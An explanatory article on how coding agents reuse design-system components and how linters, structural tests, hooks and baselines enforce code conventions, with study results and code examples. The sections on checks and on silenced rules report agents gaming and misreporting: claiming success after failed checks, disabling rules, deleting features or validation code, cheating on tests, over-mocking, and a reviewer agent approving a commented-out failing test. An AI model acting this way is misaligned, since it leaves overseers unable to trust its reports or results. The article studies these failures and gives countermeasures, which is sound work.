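Many component libraries also offer a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. The agent requests a list of components and then the documentation for the ones it needs. Gach's *Storybook MCP for React* describes such a server for Storybook, a tool for displaying and testing components. The server also lets agents test the interface they have built. Loading only what is relevant saves context. A system in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) that retrieved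 only the relevant components used 61% fewer tokens than one that loaded a whole library.

### Do agents use the design system?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that tested their own systems or products. The best independent measurement covers models that write a page from a prompt, not agents that can search a project and correct their work.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaoD2C-Bench*, gave eight models 421 page designs from a large e-commerce group. Each model received an image of the design, data on its layers, and documentation for the component library it had to use. Experienced engineers had already marked which component each part of the design required and how to configure it. The scores use a measure called F1, which combines precision `P`, the share of the model's choices that were right, with recall `R`, the share of the required choices that it made:

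```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

In a second test, the models also received the engineers' decisions and only had to put them into code. These are the averages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | From the design and documentation | With the engineers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right component (F1) | 57 | 76 |
| Right settings, where the component was right (F1) | 37 | 61 |
| Visual resemblance to the design | 80 | 80 |

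One weak model lowers these averages, but without it the first two scores in the middle column would still be only 61 and 40. Supplying the decisions raised every model's component scores but barely changed how the pages looked. A reviewer comparing screenshots would therefore miss most of the difference between a page built from the right components and one that imitates them.

Weaker evidence suggests the same is true of agents, although an agent with tools might do better because it could look up a setting and fix errors after a failed build. Onori, a designer at the software company Sanity, tested Claude models on Sanity's current design system and its replacement, with 30 runs for each combination of model and system. Inline styles, which are written directly into a page, often bypass the design system.

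| | Working builds, current system | Working builds, new system | Inline styles per run, current | Inline styles per run, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 47% | 33.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 90% | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 100% | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Sanity changed the components and the documentation together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that two design systems from the same company can produce very different results. When Onori had agents continually expand the documentation in response to feedback from test runs, the results stopped improving, and agents ignored parts of the text.

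Sanity also offered agents ready-made chunks of code to paste in. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of pages that adapted to different screen sizes rose from 7% to 93%, but inline styles also rose, from 2.4 to 7.0 per run. Like templates, pasted chunks don't change when someone improves the original.

Cai (2026), in *How We Made Our Design System Bilingual*, describes a smaller test at BILL, a financial software company. Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of four tasks twice, once with the design system's documentation and instructions and once without. One task asked for a "radio tile group", a set of large buttons from which the user picks one. Without the documentation, the agent used ordinary radio buttons, because the code called the component `in-container-selector` and nothing there connected the two names. With the documentation, it found the right component. Total token use across the four tasks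 fell from 19 million to 10.4 million. Cai acknowledges that the sample is small and that BILL's own engineers judged the quality.

The form of the description may matter as much as its presence. Atlassian, which makes software for teams, had agents build a log-in screen in an existing codebase:

| Source of design information | Average tokens used |
|---|---|
| MCP server | 3.75 million |
| None | 4.20 million |
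| Skill (instructions that the agent loads when needed) | 4.43 million |
| DESIGN.md | 7.21 million |

Agents with DESIGN.md tended to re-create components instead of importing them. Atlassian says this is because the file describes a button's colours and borders, which an agent needs to build a new button, but doesn't give the line of code that imports the existing one. In Parnas's terms, the file exposes the decisions that the component is supposed to hide. Atlassian doesn't give the number of runs and warns that the results aren't conclusive. The same file worked well for a prototype, where there were no components to import.

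Sellers of design tools report larger problems and larger benefits, with too little detail to check either. Knapsack's *Your AI Builder Has Changed* reports that 73% of agents' style decisions bypassed the design tokens, and that the agents reported no problems in any of 60 runs. Gach reports a 12.8% improvement in "code usage" with Storybook's server. ZURB, a design company, relays Figma's finding that linking designs to existing components raised quality by one point on a four-point scale. These systems may well help, but none of the reports shows how consistent a large application stays after months of work by agents. Wei and Maalej list the effect of design specifications on agents as an open question, and *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) leaves it to future research to score models by how often they reuse components.

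*Super Library Agent* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens when a shared decision changes. Agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash built sets of eight web applications, either independently or with a shared library. Another agent then wrote a policy change that affected several applications in each set. Applying it added an average of 936 lines to the independent applications and 256 to those with the library, and the new behaviour worked about equally often. Even with the library, 232 of the 256 lines were in the applications, so the change was far from a single edit. Part of the difference may also have come from the set-up, because one agent updated all the applications that shared a library, while each independent application had its own agent.

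### How shared components go wrong

An agent may bypass `DeleteButton` because it doesn't find it or because the component doesn't quite fit. BILL's documentation lists components' former names, so a search for either the old or the new name succeeds. Its instructions also require agents to look up components before writing code, and to stop for approval if none fits. Someone then has to respond each time an agent stops, and the documentation has to stay accurate. An outdated guide to BILL's data table once led agents to use deprecated features, so the company now rebuilds the documentation whenever the components change. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) goes further and lets the model only select and configure approved components. This prevents hand-made buttons, but it also rules out any page that can't be built from those components. A linter is less restrictive and can catch some bypasses.

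Local overrides are harder to notice because the agent does call the component:

```jsx
<DeleteButton name="comment" onDelete={remove} style={{ background: "#c62828" }} />
```

The version of `DeleteButton` above ignores `style`, but components in many libraries accept it. Refusing all local styling keeps the buttons identical, but every legitimate exception then requires a change to shared code. The components also have to use the tokens. In the LogRocket test, changing four lines gave every Astryx component a new theme. In shadcn/ui, another library, some corners and text sizes stayed the same because their styles were fixed in the components' code.

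A team that accepts every exception can end up with the opposite problem:

```jsx
<DeleteButton grey icon noConfirm undo typeName />
```

Five on-or-off settings allow 32 combinations, some of them nonsensical, so the agent again has an open choice to make. The remedy is a separate component for each real case, such as `DeleteButton` and `DeleteWithUndo`, built on the same tokens. This repeats some code and gives agents more names to find. Sung and colleagues saw a similar problem when they simply told an agent to move common code into a library. Erosion, the share of complexity in the most complex functions, rose from 0.10 to 0.16. It stayed at 0.10 when the system first identified matching code and told the agent where each piece was used. Merz (2026), in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, complains that agents avoid repetition "to a fault". That is one programmer's impression, and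 it seems to conflict with the duplication that Ma and colleagues measured. Both could be true if agents split their own code into needless helpers while overlooking useful existing ones.

Finally, a flaw in a shared component reaches every page that uses it. Such flaws are common in written specifications. Wei and Maalej found that 43% of the distinct DESIGN.md files that define component tokens had at least one combination of text and background colours with too little contrast under a common accessibility guideline. An agent that follows such a file may produce hard-to-read text on every page. A team therefore has to test shared components more thoroughly than ordinary pages and have a person review changes to them, which makes those changes slower. For `DeleteButton`, one test should check that nothing disappears until the user confirms. The 40 existing tests would still pass if a careless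 edit removed the confirmation step.

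## Automated checks that enforce conventions

An agent can write its own red button even if the project has a shared `DeleteButton`. A written rule prevents this only if the agent applies it while building the page. An automated check inspects the finished code, so it can find the duplicate button even if the agent never read the rule.

### The check-and-repair loop

Suppose an agent adds a delete button to the members page and gives it the colour `#c62828`. With a check in place, the session continues like this:

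1. The agent saves its edit to `Members.jsx`.
2. The harness runs a linter on the file.
3. The linter prints an error with the line number, the offending colour and what to use instead.
4. The harness adds the error to the model's context.
5. The agent replaces the colour with `var(--color-danger)`.
6. The linter runs again and finds nothing, so the agent moves on.

Agents read an instruction file at the start of a session, and in McMillan's experiment compliance fell as the session went on. An automated check reports an error just after the mistake, points to the line, and repeats the error on every run until the code changes. A required check also makes following the convention a condition of finishing the task, which matters because agents seem to neglect rules they can ignore and still finish.

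But the check has to start without relying on the agent to remember it. "Run the linter before you finish" is also a written rule, and Yang and colleagues found that quoting such a rule to agents made no real difference. Claude Code and some other harnesses therefore support hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. In a January 2026 post, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, complains that rules files and memory files "just add text" that an agent can disregard, although several of the group's own remedies, such as putting the relevant rules at the top of the prompt, also add text.

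Even when a check runs, the agent may not fix every error it finds. *Opera* (2026) describes a session in which TypeScript's type checker reported two errors in one file. The agent fixed one, then started searching another file, though the second error still appeared on every run. Agents also overstate how well they have checked their code, as they did in 13 of the 32 reviews of agents' work summarised in *AgentLens* (2026). In one case, the agent claimed success after a formatting check had failed. A team therefore needs to run the checks again outside the session, where a failure can block the merge whatever the agent reports.

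### Kinds of check, and where they run

| Check | What it examines | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Spacing, brackets and line breaks, which it corrects itself | Brackets the guidelines leave out |
| Linter | Patterns in the source code | A hard-coded red |
| Type checker | Whether values fit the code that uses them | Code that reads `amount` after it became `amountCents` |
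| Structural test | How the parts of a program are organised | A page that reads the database directly |
| Visual comparison test | Screenshots of the running program | A delete button that turned grey after an edit |

ArchUnit is a library for writing structural tests in Java, which run alongside a project's ordinary tests. This one fails if any code in the `pages` package uses code in the `database` package:

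```java
@Test
void pagesDoNotUseTheDatabaseDirectly() {
    JavaClasses code = new ClassFileImporter().importPackages("com.example.shop");
    noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..pages..")
        .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..database..")
        .check(code);
}
```

A structural test can also require something to be present. For example, it could check that every function that handles a deletion calls `require_permission`. That one test would cover all 40 delete controls and any that agents add later.

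Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tested many kinds of check while rebuilding a small dashboard with agents (*Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, 2026). One structural rule barred data-fetching code from importing code in the layer above it, and its error message listed all the layers and what each was for. Agents broke the layering rules a handful of times and corrected the code after seeing the errors. Böckeler also had to require every new file to be in a known folder, because the other rules would not have covered code in a new folder.

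A visual comparison test takes a screenshot of a page and compares it with an approved image. It can catch a careless edit to `DeleteButton` that changes dozens of pages. It is less useful for a new page, which has no approved image yet. If someone approves the first screenshot without noticing that the red is wrong, the test will compare later screenshots with the wrong red.

Formatters and linters are fast enough to run after every edit, but some of the errors they report may be misleading. If an agent imports a function in one edit and uses it in the next, the linter will report an unused import in between. Type checkers, structural tests and quick functional tests fit better before a commit, when the change should be complete. Before a merge, continuous integration can repeat all of these checks on a clean machine and add slower ones, such as visual comparisons.

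### A complete rule against hard-coded colours

The application with 40 delete controls has its approved colours in `tokens.css`. The team wants to reject colours written anywhere else. Here is a rule for ESLint, a common JavaScript linter, that covers styles written directly into a page:

```js
const COLOUR = /#[0-9a-f]{3,8}\b|\b(rgb|hsl|oklch)a?\(/i;

export default {
  meta: {
    type: "problem",
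    schema: [],
    messages: {
      hardCoded:
        "Hard-coded colour {{value}}. Use a token from src/tokens.css, " +
        "such as var(--color-danger) for controls that delete data.",
    },
  },
  create(context) {
    return {
      'JSXAttribute[name.name="style"] Literal'(node) {
        if (COLOUR.test(node.value)) {
          context.report({ node, messageId: "hardCoded", data: { value: node.value } });
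        }
      },
    };
  },
};
```

The first line describes what a colour looks like. The line that begins with `'JSXAttribute` limits the search to `style` settings. For the button on the members page, the agent would see:

```
src/pages/Members.jsx
  12:34  error  Hard-coded colour #c62828. Use a token from src/tokens.css,
                such as var(--color-danger) for controls that delete data.
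```

**Stylesheets.** These need a second linter, such as Stylelint. Stylelint's *color-no-hex* rule rejects `#333` but allows `black` and `rgb(0, 0, 0)`, so the team has to combine it with two other rules and switch all three off for the token file:

```json
{
  "rules": {
    "color-no-hex": [true, { "message": "Use a token from tokens.css, not %s" }],
    "color-named": "never",
    "function-disallowed-list": ["rgb", "rgba", "hsl", "hsla", "hwb", "lch", "oklch"]
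  },
  "overrides": [{
    "files": ["src/tokens.css"],
    "rules": {
      "color-no-hex": null, "color-named": null, "function-disallowed-list": null
    }
  }]
}
```

Listing every forbidden format is error-prone. Mozilla's *use-design-tokens* rule for Firefox instead requires declarations to use a design token. It also rejects a colour stored in a new local variable, which the ESLint rule above would miss.

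**An exception.** A bank's logo may have to be a particular red. The developer, or the agent, can switch the rule off for one line and give a reason after the two dashes:

```jsx
{/* eslint-disable-next-line project/no-hard-coded-colour -- the bank specifies this red */}
<BankLogo style={{ color: "#b00020" }} />
```

Shopify asks developers to give such a reason when they depart from its design system on purpose.

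**A test of the rule.** In an interview on the podcast SE Radio, Böckeler says that checks that always pass would arouse suspicion. The code may be clean, or the rule may be broken. ESLint comes with a tool for testing rules, which requires at least one example that should pass and one that should fail:

```js
new RuleTester({
  languageOptions: { parserOptions: { ecmaFeatures: { jsx: true } } },
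}).run("no-hard-coded-colour", rule, {
  valid: [
    '<button style={{ background: "var(--color-danger)" }} />',
    '<a href="#add">Add an invoice</a>',
  ],
  invalid: [{
    code: '<button style={{ background: "#c62828" }} />',
    errors: [{ messageId: "hardCoded" }],
  }],
});
```

The second valid example includes a link to `#add` because `#add` is also a colour code. A rule that searched the whole page for colour codes would wrongly report the link.

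**A baseline.** The existing pages contain dozens of hard-coded colours, and switching the rule on would make every one of them an error. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a way round this. The command `eslint --suppress-rule project/no-hard-coded-colour` counts the existing violations in each file and records them:

```json
{
  "src/pages/Orders.jsx":   { "project/no-hard-coded-colour": { "count": 1 } },
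  "src/pages/Invoices.jsx": { "project/no-hard-coded-colour": { "count": 2 } }
}
```

ESLint then ignores one hard-coded colour on the orders page and two on the invoices page. If an agent adds a third to the invoices page, ESLint reports all three, because the baseline stores only a count for each file. When somebody fixes an old colour, ESLint fails until they also lower the count, so the baseline shrinks as the code improves. But if an agent removes one hard-coded colour from a file and adds another, the check still passes because the count hasn't changed.

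ArchUnit has a similar feature for structural tests. The stream-processing project Apache Flink uses it and tells contributors to rework their change before they consider recording a new violation.

### Guidance before the act, feedback after it

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler calls anything that steers an agent before it acts a guide, and anything that examines the result afterwards a sensor. Either can be deterministic, meaning that an ordinary program does the work, or rely on a language model's judgment:

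| | Deterministic | Relies on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | A tool that makes the same edit across a whole project | An instruction file |
| After the agent acts | A linter, type checker or structural test | A review by another agent |

Böckeler argues for using both guides and sensors, because an agent that gets only feedback from sensors will keep making and repairing the same mistakes, and a team that relies only on guides never finds out whether they worked.

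Deterministic checks take milliseconds to seconds, cost almost nothing and give the same answer each time. Reviews by a model are slower, use tokens and can vary. When Böckeler had Claude Opus 4.7 review the dashboard's structure twice, the second review found a problem that the first had missed. But the model also found things that no linter had reported. For example, two pages requested data from the server the same way, and an agent had reimplemented it differently on a third.

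Models can also raise many false alarms when the violation they are looking for is rare. Suppose a model checks new functions for a missing permission check. It catches 95% of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If 2% of functions are faulty, the share of its warnings that are right is:

```
(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28
```

With these invented rates, almost three in four warnings would be false. Measured rates aren't much better. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a precision of 81% and a recall of 95% for models that inspected thousands of warnings from static analysers, which examine code without running it. About one in five of the warnings the models picked out was wrong, even though an analyser had already narrowed the search. A structural test would find every function that lacks the call to `require_permission`,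 but it couldn't detect whether a function checks for the right permission. Böckeler suggests running the checks that use little compute on every change and the more compute-intensive reviews less often.

### The OpenAI project

The OpenAI team whose repository grew to about a million lines in five months combined nearly all of these methods. Codex wrote both the product and the checks. Agents did most of the code review, so people weren't required to review the code.

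The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. According to Lopopolo, the file crowded out the task and the relevant code, and when everything was marked as important, agents couldn't tell what mattered. Rules went out of date, and no program could easily check whether they were still true. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of documents. Linters check that the documents are up to date and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

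This seems to conflict with McMillan's finding that longer files did not reduce compliance. But Lopopolo doesn't measure the failed file's effect or give its length, which may have been much more than McMillan's 500 lines. The trouble with outdated rules, however, is consistent with Xu and Wu's experiment, in which agents usually obeyed such rules.

The team also divided each area of the product into a fixed order of layers, from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction, and services that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these rules. Other linters check the names of data types, the format of log messages and the size of files. Error messages go into the agent's context, so the team wrote them as instructions for fixing the problem. The team turned rules into code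 when written guidance didn't work.

These checks did not stop the drift, and the Friday clean-ups became unmanageable as output grew. The team then wrote down a set of principles, such as using shared packages instead of new helper functions, and scheduled Codex agents to look for code that breaks them. These agents grade each part of the product and propose small fixes. Most fixes take a person less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

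The account is detailed but has no comparison group. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but it doesn't report how many violations the linters caught. It introduced several measures together, so their separate effects are unknown. It also let few checks block a merge, because it considered mistakes easy to correct later. That may be reasonable for an internal test version with hundreds of users, but riskier for software that handles other people's invoices. Lopopolo writes that the team does not yet know how well such a codebase stays coherent over years.

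### Experiments on feedback from checks

In the most direct controlled test, *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code or a requirement that each new command have a test. Claude Code then attempted each repair five times with each of three models. In one condition, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions by itself and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no finished fix. A repair counted only if the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

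| | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many changes as the larger Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The benefit came from rules that an agent can't infer from the code. By a looser count that didn't require the code to compile, the three models working alone succeeded in 44 of 45 runs on defects visible in the code, such as calls to a function that no longer existed. On architecture rules, they succeeded in 37 of 135 runs alone and 121 with findings.

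The results probably overstate what a typical team would gain. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the checker was set up with the types of rule that the defects broke. Agents that received the checker's findings could also have a second session if problems remained. More importantly, agents without the findings usually had to guess the rules, because only four of the ten projects had instruction files, and only some of those covered the planted defects. The experiment therefore doesn't compare checking a rule with giving agents the same rule in writing, and written rules alone would probably have produced some of the improvement.

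Off-the-shelf tools didn't supply the missing rules. Nine free linters, analysers and compilers with standard settings together found 8 of the 31 defects, and Rust's build tools found six of those. A review by GitHub Copilot, also with default settings, did not significantly raise the repair rate for Haiku or Sonnet. On five pull requests with no defects, both models made unnecessary code changes in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. When CodeAssure reported nothing, the agents left the code alone every time, but they had been told only to fix findings.

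Changes that satisfy an automated check can still break the code. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 13,061 working programs with their linter warnings and asked for cleaner versions that did the same thing. GPT-5.4-mini broke 32% of the programs and removed 90% of the warnings in the rest. Ordinary automatic fixers broke 24% of the programs and removed only 26% of the warnings. The models had a single attempt and could not run the tests, so an agent that can repeatedly check and repair its work should do better. The programs were also solutions to coding contest problems, and most were short.

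In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared a feedback loop, which calls the model several times, with the simpler method of using the same number of calls to generate several versions and pick the best. The loop did better only on the number of issues counted by its own analyser. A language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models tested. This is a serious objection to using a linter as a general measure of quality, but it matters less for a convention like the colour rule, where removing the violations is the whole purpose.

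### False alarms, misses and what no check can express

A false alarm does more harm with an agent than with an experienced programmer, who would probably ignore it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) tested an analyser that interrupted models as they wrote code and inserted its warnings. The warnings helped most when the fix was confined to one place. When a warning contradicted the task, the models tended to follow it and break the program. The paper recommends filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

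Conflicting checks cause similar problems. Böckeler's limits on file and function length led agents to split the interface into smaller and smaller components. The components then had to pass long lists of values down to one another, which no rule forbade.

An incomplete report can also mislead an agent. In one of Wynter's pull requests, four calls to a function lacked a newly required value, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call. Without CodeAssure, it had fixed the whole problem every time. The larger models weren't misled, because they gave the new value a default, which repaired all four calls.

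Simple programs can't enforce some other conventions. The colour rule accepts `var(--color-success)` on a delete button, even though that would make the button green. A structural test can require a confirmation step, but it can't determine whether deleting a comment needs one. Duplicate finders miss functions that do the same job but are written differently. Böckeler adds that neither programs nor model reviews reliably catch a misunderstood request or an unnecessary feature. For choices like these, a check can at most point a person to the code that needs review.

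### Silenced rules and weakened tests

An agent can make a check pass without fixing the code. It can add a comment that switches the rule off, loosen the rule's settings, remove the code that broke the rule, or change a test to expect the wrong result.

Wynter measured one of these, the removal of the feature that contained the defect. These are the numbers out of 125 runs:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
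|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| With findings | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| With findings and a check for deleted files | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Deleting a faulty new file removes the defect that a pull request introduced, but it also removes the feature someone wanted. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have put Fable working alone at 80% instead of 45%. In two Python pull requests, the check for deleted files missed some agents that kept the file and deleted only the validation code that broke the rule.

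Agents also exploit tests. The tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that passes on five benchmarks obtained by breaking the rules generally rose with successive models before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. The results may differ because a capable model has less need to cheat when an honest solution exists. When a check wrongly flags correct code, an agent has no honest way to pass, so it may be more likely to silence the check.

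In ordinary work, open tampering with tests seems to be rare. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 472 agent-written performance fixes that changed test files, and only three removed tests. Subtler weakening is harder to count. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Mocks stand in for parts of the program and are often legitimate, but a test that replaces the permission check with a mock will pass even if the real check is broken.

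None of these studies measured how often agents silence linter rules. Böckeler let agents silence a rule if they gave a reason, and raise a limit slightly when a repair wasn't worthwhile. They often raised the complexity limit, and the error message for that rule was the only one without a note that raising the limit should be exceptional. Böckeler found the resulting list of exceptions a good place to start reviewing.

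The usual countermeasures are:

| Way round the check | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| A comment that switches the rule off | Require a reason, and report every such comment |
| Looser settings or a larger baseline | Make these files read-only for the agent, or require a person to approve changes |
| A deleted feature | Report removed files and functions as violations |
| A weakened test | Keep some tests hidden, and test the tests |

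Reporting every exception to a rule usually takes one setting. Stylelint has an option that reports any comment disabling a given rule. The security scanner Semgrep can ignore comments that disable its rules, but *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that a Cisco tool built on Semgrep didn't use that option. Adding `# nosemgrep` to a dangerous line of code left no trace of the warning in the tool's reports.

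Exceptions should also be narrow. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which repairs warnings automatically, instructs its model to suppress a warning on a single line where possible, because an exception for a whole class would also hide future violations. *AgenticTyper* (2026), which adds types to old JavaScript projects, has agents mark an error for human review if it reveals a real bug. After each edit, a hook also compares the compiled program with the original and raises an alert if the agent cleared an error by changing what the program does.

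A reviewing agent is a weaker safeguard than a file the coding agent can't edit. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had instructions to forbid changes to a test. It refused to let a colleague disable the whole test, but one round later it approved a request to comment out the failing line.

A team can check its tests with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether any test fails. The tests for Böckeler's dashboard ran every statement in one file, so the file appeared to be fully covered, but the tool made 13 changes to it that caused no test to fail.

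## Turning existing practice into rules and checks

A team can enforce a convention only after somebody has stated it, and many conventions exist only as habits in the code. Suppose 34 of the 40 delete functions in the invented application write a line to a log before deleting anything. The team can't tell from that count whether the logging is a rule because the company's auditors need it, an accident that later agents copied from the first one, or a leftover from the search for a bug that somebody fixed last year.

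Copying also makes the number of matching examples look like stronger evidence than it is. Google's *Knowledge Sharing* defines "parroting" as copying code without understanding its purpose, often assuming it must be there for a reason. Agents copy the patterns in nearby files so reliably that 34 matching functions may all come from one decision.

### Learning names from code

Allamanis and colleagues posed the problem of inferring conventions from code in 2014 and built a tool for it, Naturalize, which handles names and formatting. It learns how likely each short sequence of tokens is in a project. When a programmer asks about a variable's name, the tool tries other names that the project uses in similar places and compares the results:

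```
gap = (log P(code with the new name) - log P(code as written)) / N
```

Here `P` is the probability the tool assigns to a piece of code, and `N` is the number of tokens in it. The tool suggests a new name only if the gap is large enough, so it makes no suggestion where the project has no consistent convention. In a test on ten Java projects, it recovered the original name 94% of the time, even when it had to make suggestions at half of the possible places.

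The researchers also sent 18 of the tool's suggested renamings to real projects, which accepted 14. In JUnit, a testing framework, the tool found a real inconsistency but suggested the wrong name. The developers turned down its change from `e` to `t` because their convention was `e`. When the researchers showed them the code that had led to the suggestion, the developers renamed the variables there instead.

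### From Jinja's filters to a rule

RepoNorm, which He and colleagues presented in October 2026, covers more than names and also looks for the limits of each convention. They define a norm as four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example from the delete controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | What the code should do | Ask for confirmation |
| Scope | Which files it covers | `src/pages/**` |
| Condition | When it applies | The control deletes a record |
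| Exception | Where it doesn't apply | Comments, which offer "Undo" |

Their main example comes from Jinja, the template library. Its filters are small functions that a template applies to a value, such as picking the first item from a list. A language model reads the code and notices that two filters treat an empty list alike. In simplified form:

```python
def first(env, items):
    try:
        return next(iter(items))
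    except StopIteration:
        return env.undefined("No first item")

def random(env, items):
    try:
        return choice(items)
    except IndexError:
        return env.undefined("No random item")
```

The two functions catch different errors, but both return an "undefined" value, whose behaviour Jinja users can configure. The model hypothesises that any filter that turns a list into a single value returns "undefined" if the list is empty. An ordinary program then lists every function in the file, and a model checks whether each one supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.

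| Filter | Result for an empty list | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| `first`, `last`, `random`, `min`, `max` | "undefined" | Supported |
| `sum` | The starting value, normally 0 | Contradicted |
| `join` | An empty piece of text | Contradicted |

RepoNorm narrows the hypothesis to filters that select an item from the list, then checks again. A tool that accepted any pattern with a large majority might have kept the original hypothesis, since five of the seven filters fit it. If an agent then changed `sum` to match, an invoice with no lines would have an undefined total.

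Any hypothesis can be made to fit by excluding the cases that contradict it, so narrowing one needs a justification beyond a good fit. Here, the justification is that an empty list has a sum but no first item. RepoNorm also allows only one narrowing at this stage, and it doesn't treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence because they share a helper function.

In a second check, a model is then given the evidence for the rule but not the first stage's overall verdict. If a question remains, RepoNorm can search the project's history. Jinja's history shows that the developers kept this behaviour when they reorganised the filters. Whatever the history shows, RepoNorm accepts a rule only if the current code supports it.

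RepoNorm puts the accepted norms in text files arranged by the folders they apply to, and labels each norm as required, recommended or observed. The Jinja rule is "observed" because its only support is the code. RepoNorm separately collects norms that the project has written down in contribution guides and settings.

### Whether the norms help agents

He and colleagues ran their 121 tasks with and without these files. The first six rows give the average share of applicable norms that agents met:

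| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms, without RepoNorm | 65.6% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| All norms, with RepoNorm | 72.6% | 68.7% | 63.4% |
| Contribution requirements, without | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Contribution requirements, with | 49.2% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Behaviour, without | 96.5% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Behaviour, with | 96.0% | 93.8% | 90.3% |
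| Tasks solved, without | 59.5% | 44.6% | 30.6% |
| Tasks solved, with | 68.6% | 52.1% | 36.4% |

With RepoNorm, overall compliance rose by between 7.42% and 10.77% in relative terms, or about five to seven percentage points. Compliance with contribution requirements, such as tests and changelog entries, rose by between 32% and 45%. The increase in solved tasks was not statistically significant. Ordinary documentation generated by another system, CodeWiki, didn't consistently improve compliance, so having more documentation to read doesn't alone explain the gains. Even with RepoNorm, the best model solved the task and met every applicable norm in only 10 of 121 cases.

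Because He and colleagues didn't test written and inferred norms separately, their results give little evidence about the value of inferring unwritten conventions. Projects often write down their contribution requirements, so a good summary of the contribution guide might have produced much of the improvement. Norms like the Jinja rule concern behaviour, where agents already did well and RepoNorm made no clear difference.

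They also checked the norms for accuracy and coverage. GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of 300 to be correct in every detail, and it mostly agreed with two human reviewers on a smaller sample. But the files fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms that mattered for the tasks. When another model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 84 of 160, but the share judged fully correct fell to 75%. The average set of files also grew from about 140 norms to about 450, of which over 100 would contain some error.

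Producing a set took about nine minutes. The larger cost came later, as agents with the files used 34% more tokens on the tasks.

### From a sentence to a check

Once a team has a rule in words, an existing linter may already be able to enforce it, but someone has to find the right setting among hundreds. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Manual?*, had GPT-4o do this. Google's guide for Java, for example, puts the tags in documentation comments in a fixed order and forbids empty descriptions. The model first rewrites this as separate rules in a small formal language:

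```
Mandatory: Order of [BlockTag] is [@param, @return, @throws, @deprecated]
Mandatory: No [EmptyDescription] for [@param, @return, @throws, @deprecated]
```

The researchers had the model describe the linter's settings in the same language, so it can now compare like with like. It picks the settings that seem to match, chooses their options, and checks that each one really means the same as the rule. Finally, it writes the file that the linter reads. For Checkstyle, a Java linter, the result should look like this:

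```xml
<module name="AtclauseOrder">
  <property name="tagOrder" value="@param, @return, @throws, @deprecated"/>
</module>
<module name="NonEmptyAtclauseDescription"/>
```

The researchers compared the output with settings that they and outside experts had written by hand:

| | Java guide, Checkstyle | JavaScript guide, ESLint |
|---|---|---|
| Standards in the guide | 68 | 149 |
| Standards that no setting can enforce | 28% | 60% |
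| Standards handled correctly | 72% | 71% |
| Generated settings that were right | 69% | 76% |
| Required settings that the model found | 70% | 63% |

A program that always answered "no setting exists" would score 60% for JavaScript, because that answer counts as correct when it is true, so the 71% is only a modest improvement. The Java result is a clearer success, because GPT-4o got only 38% right when it had the linter's documentation but not the intermediate steps. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but it still couldn't find settings that the linter doesn't have.

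In a small trial, people who could refer to the generated settings answered 95% of questions correctly, compared with 24% for people who couldn't. The suggestions seem to have been right every time, so the trial doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

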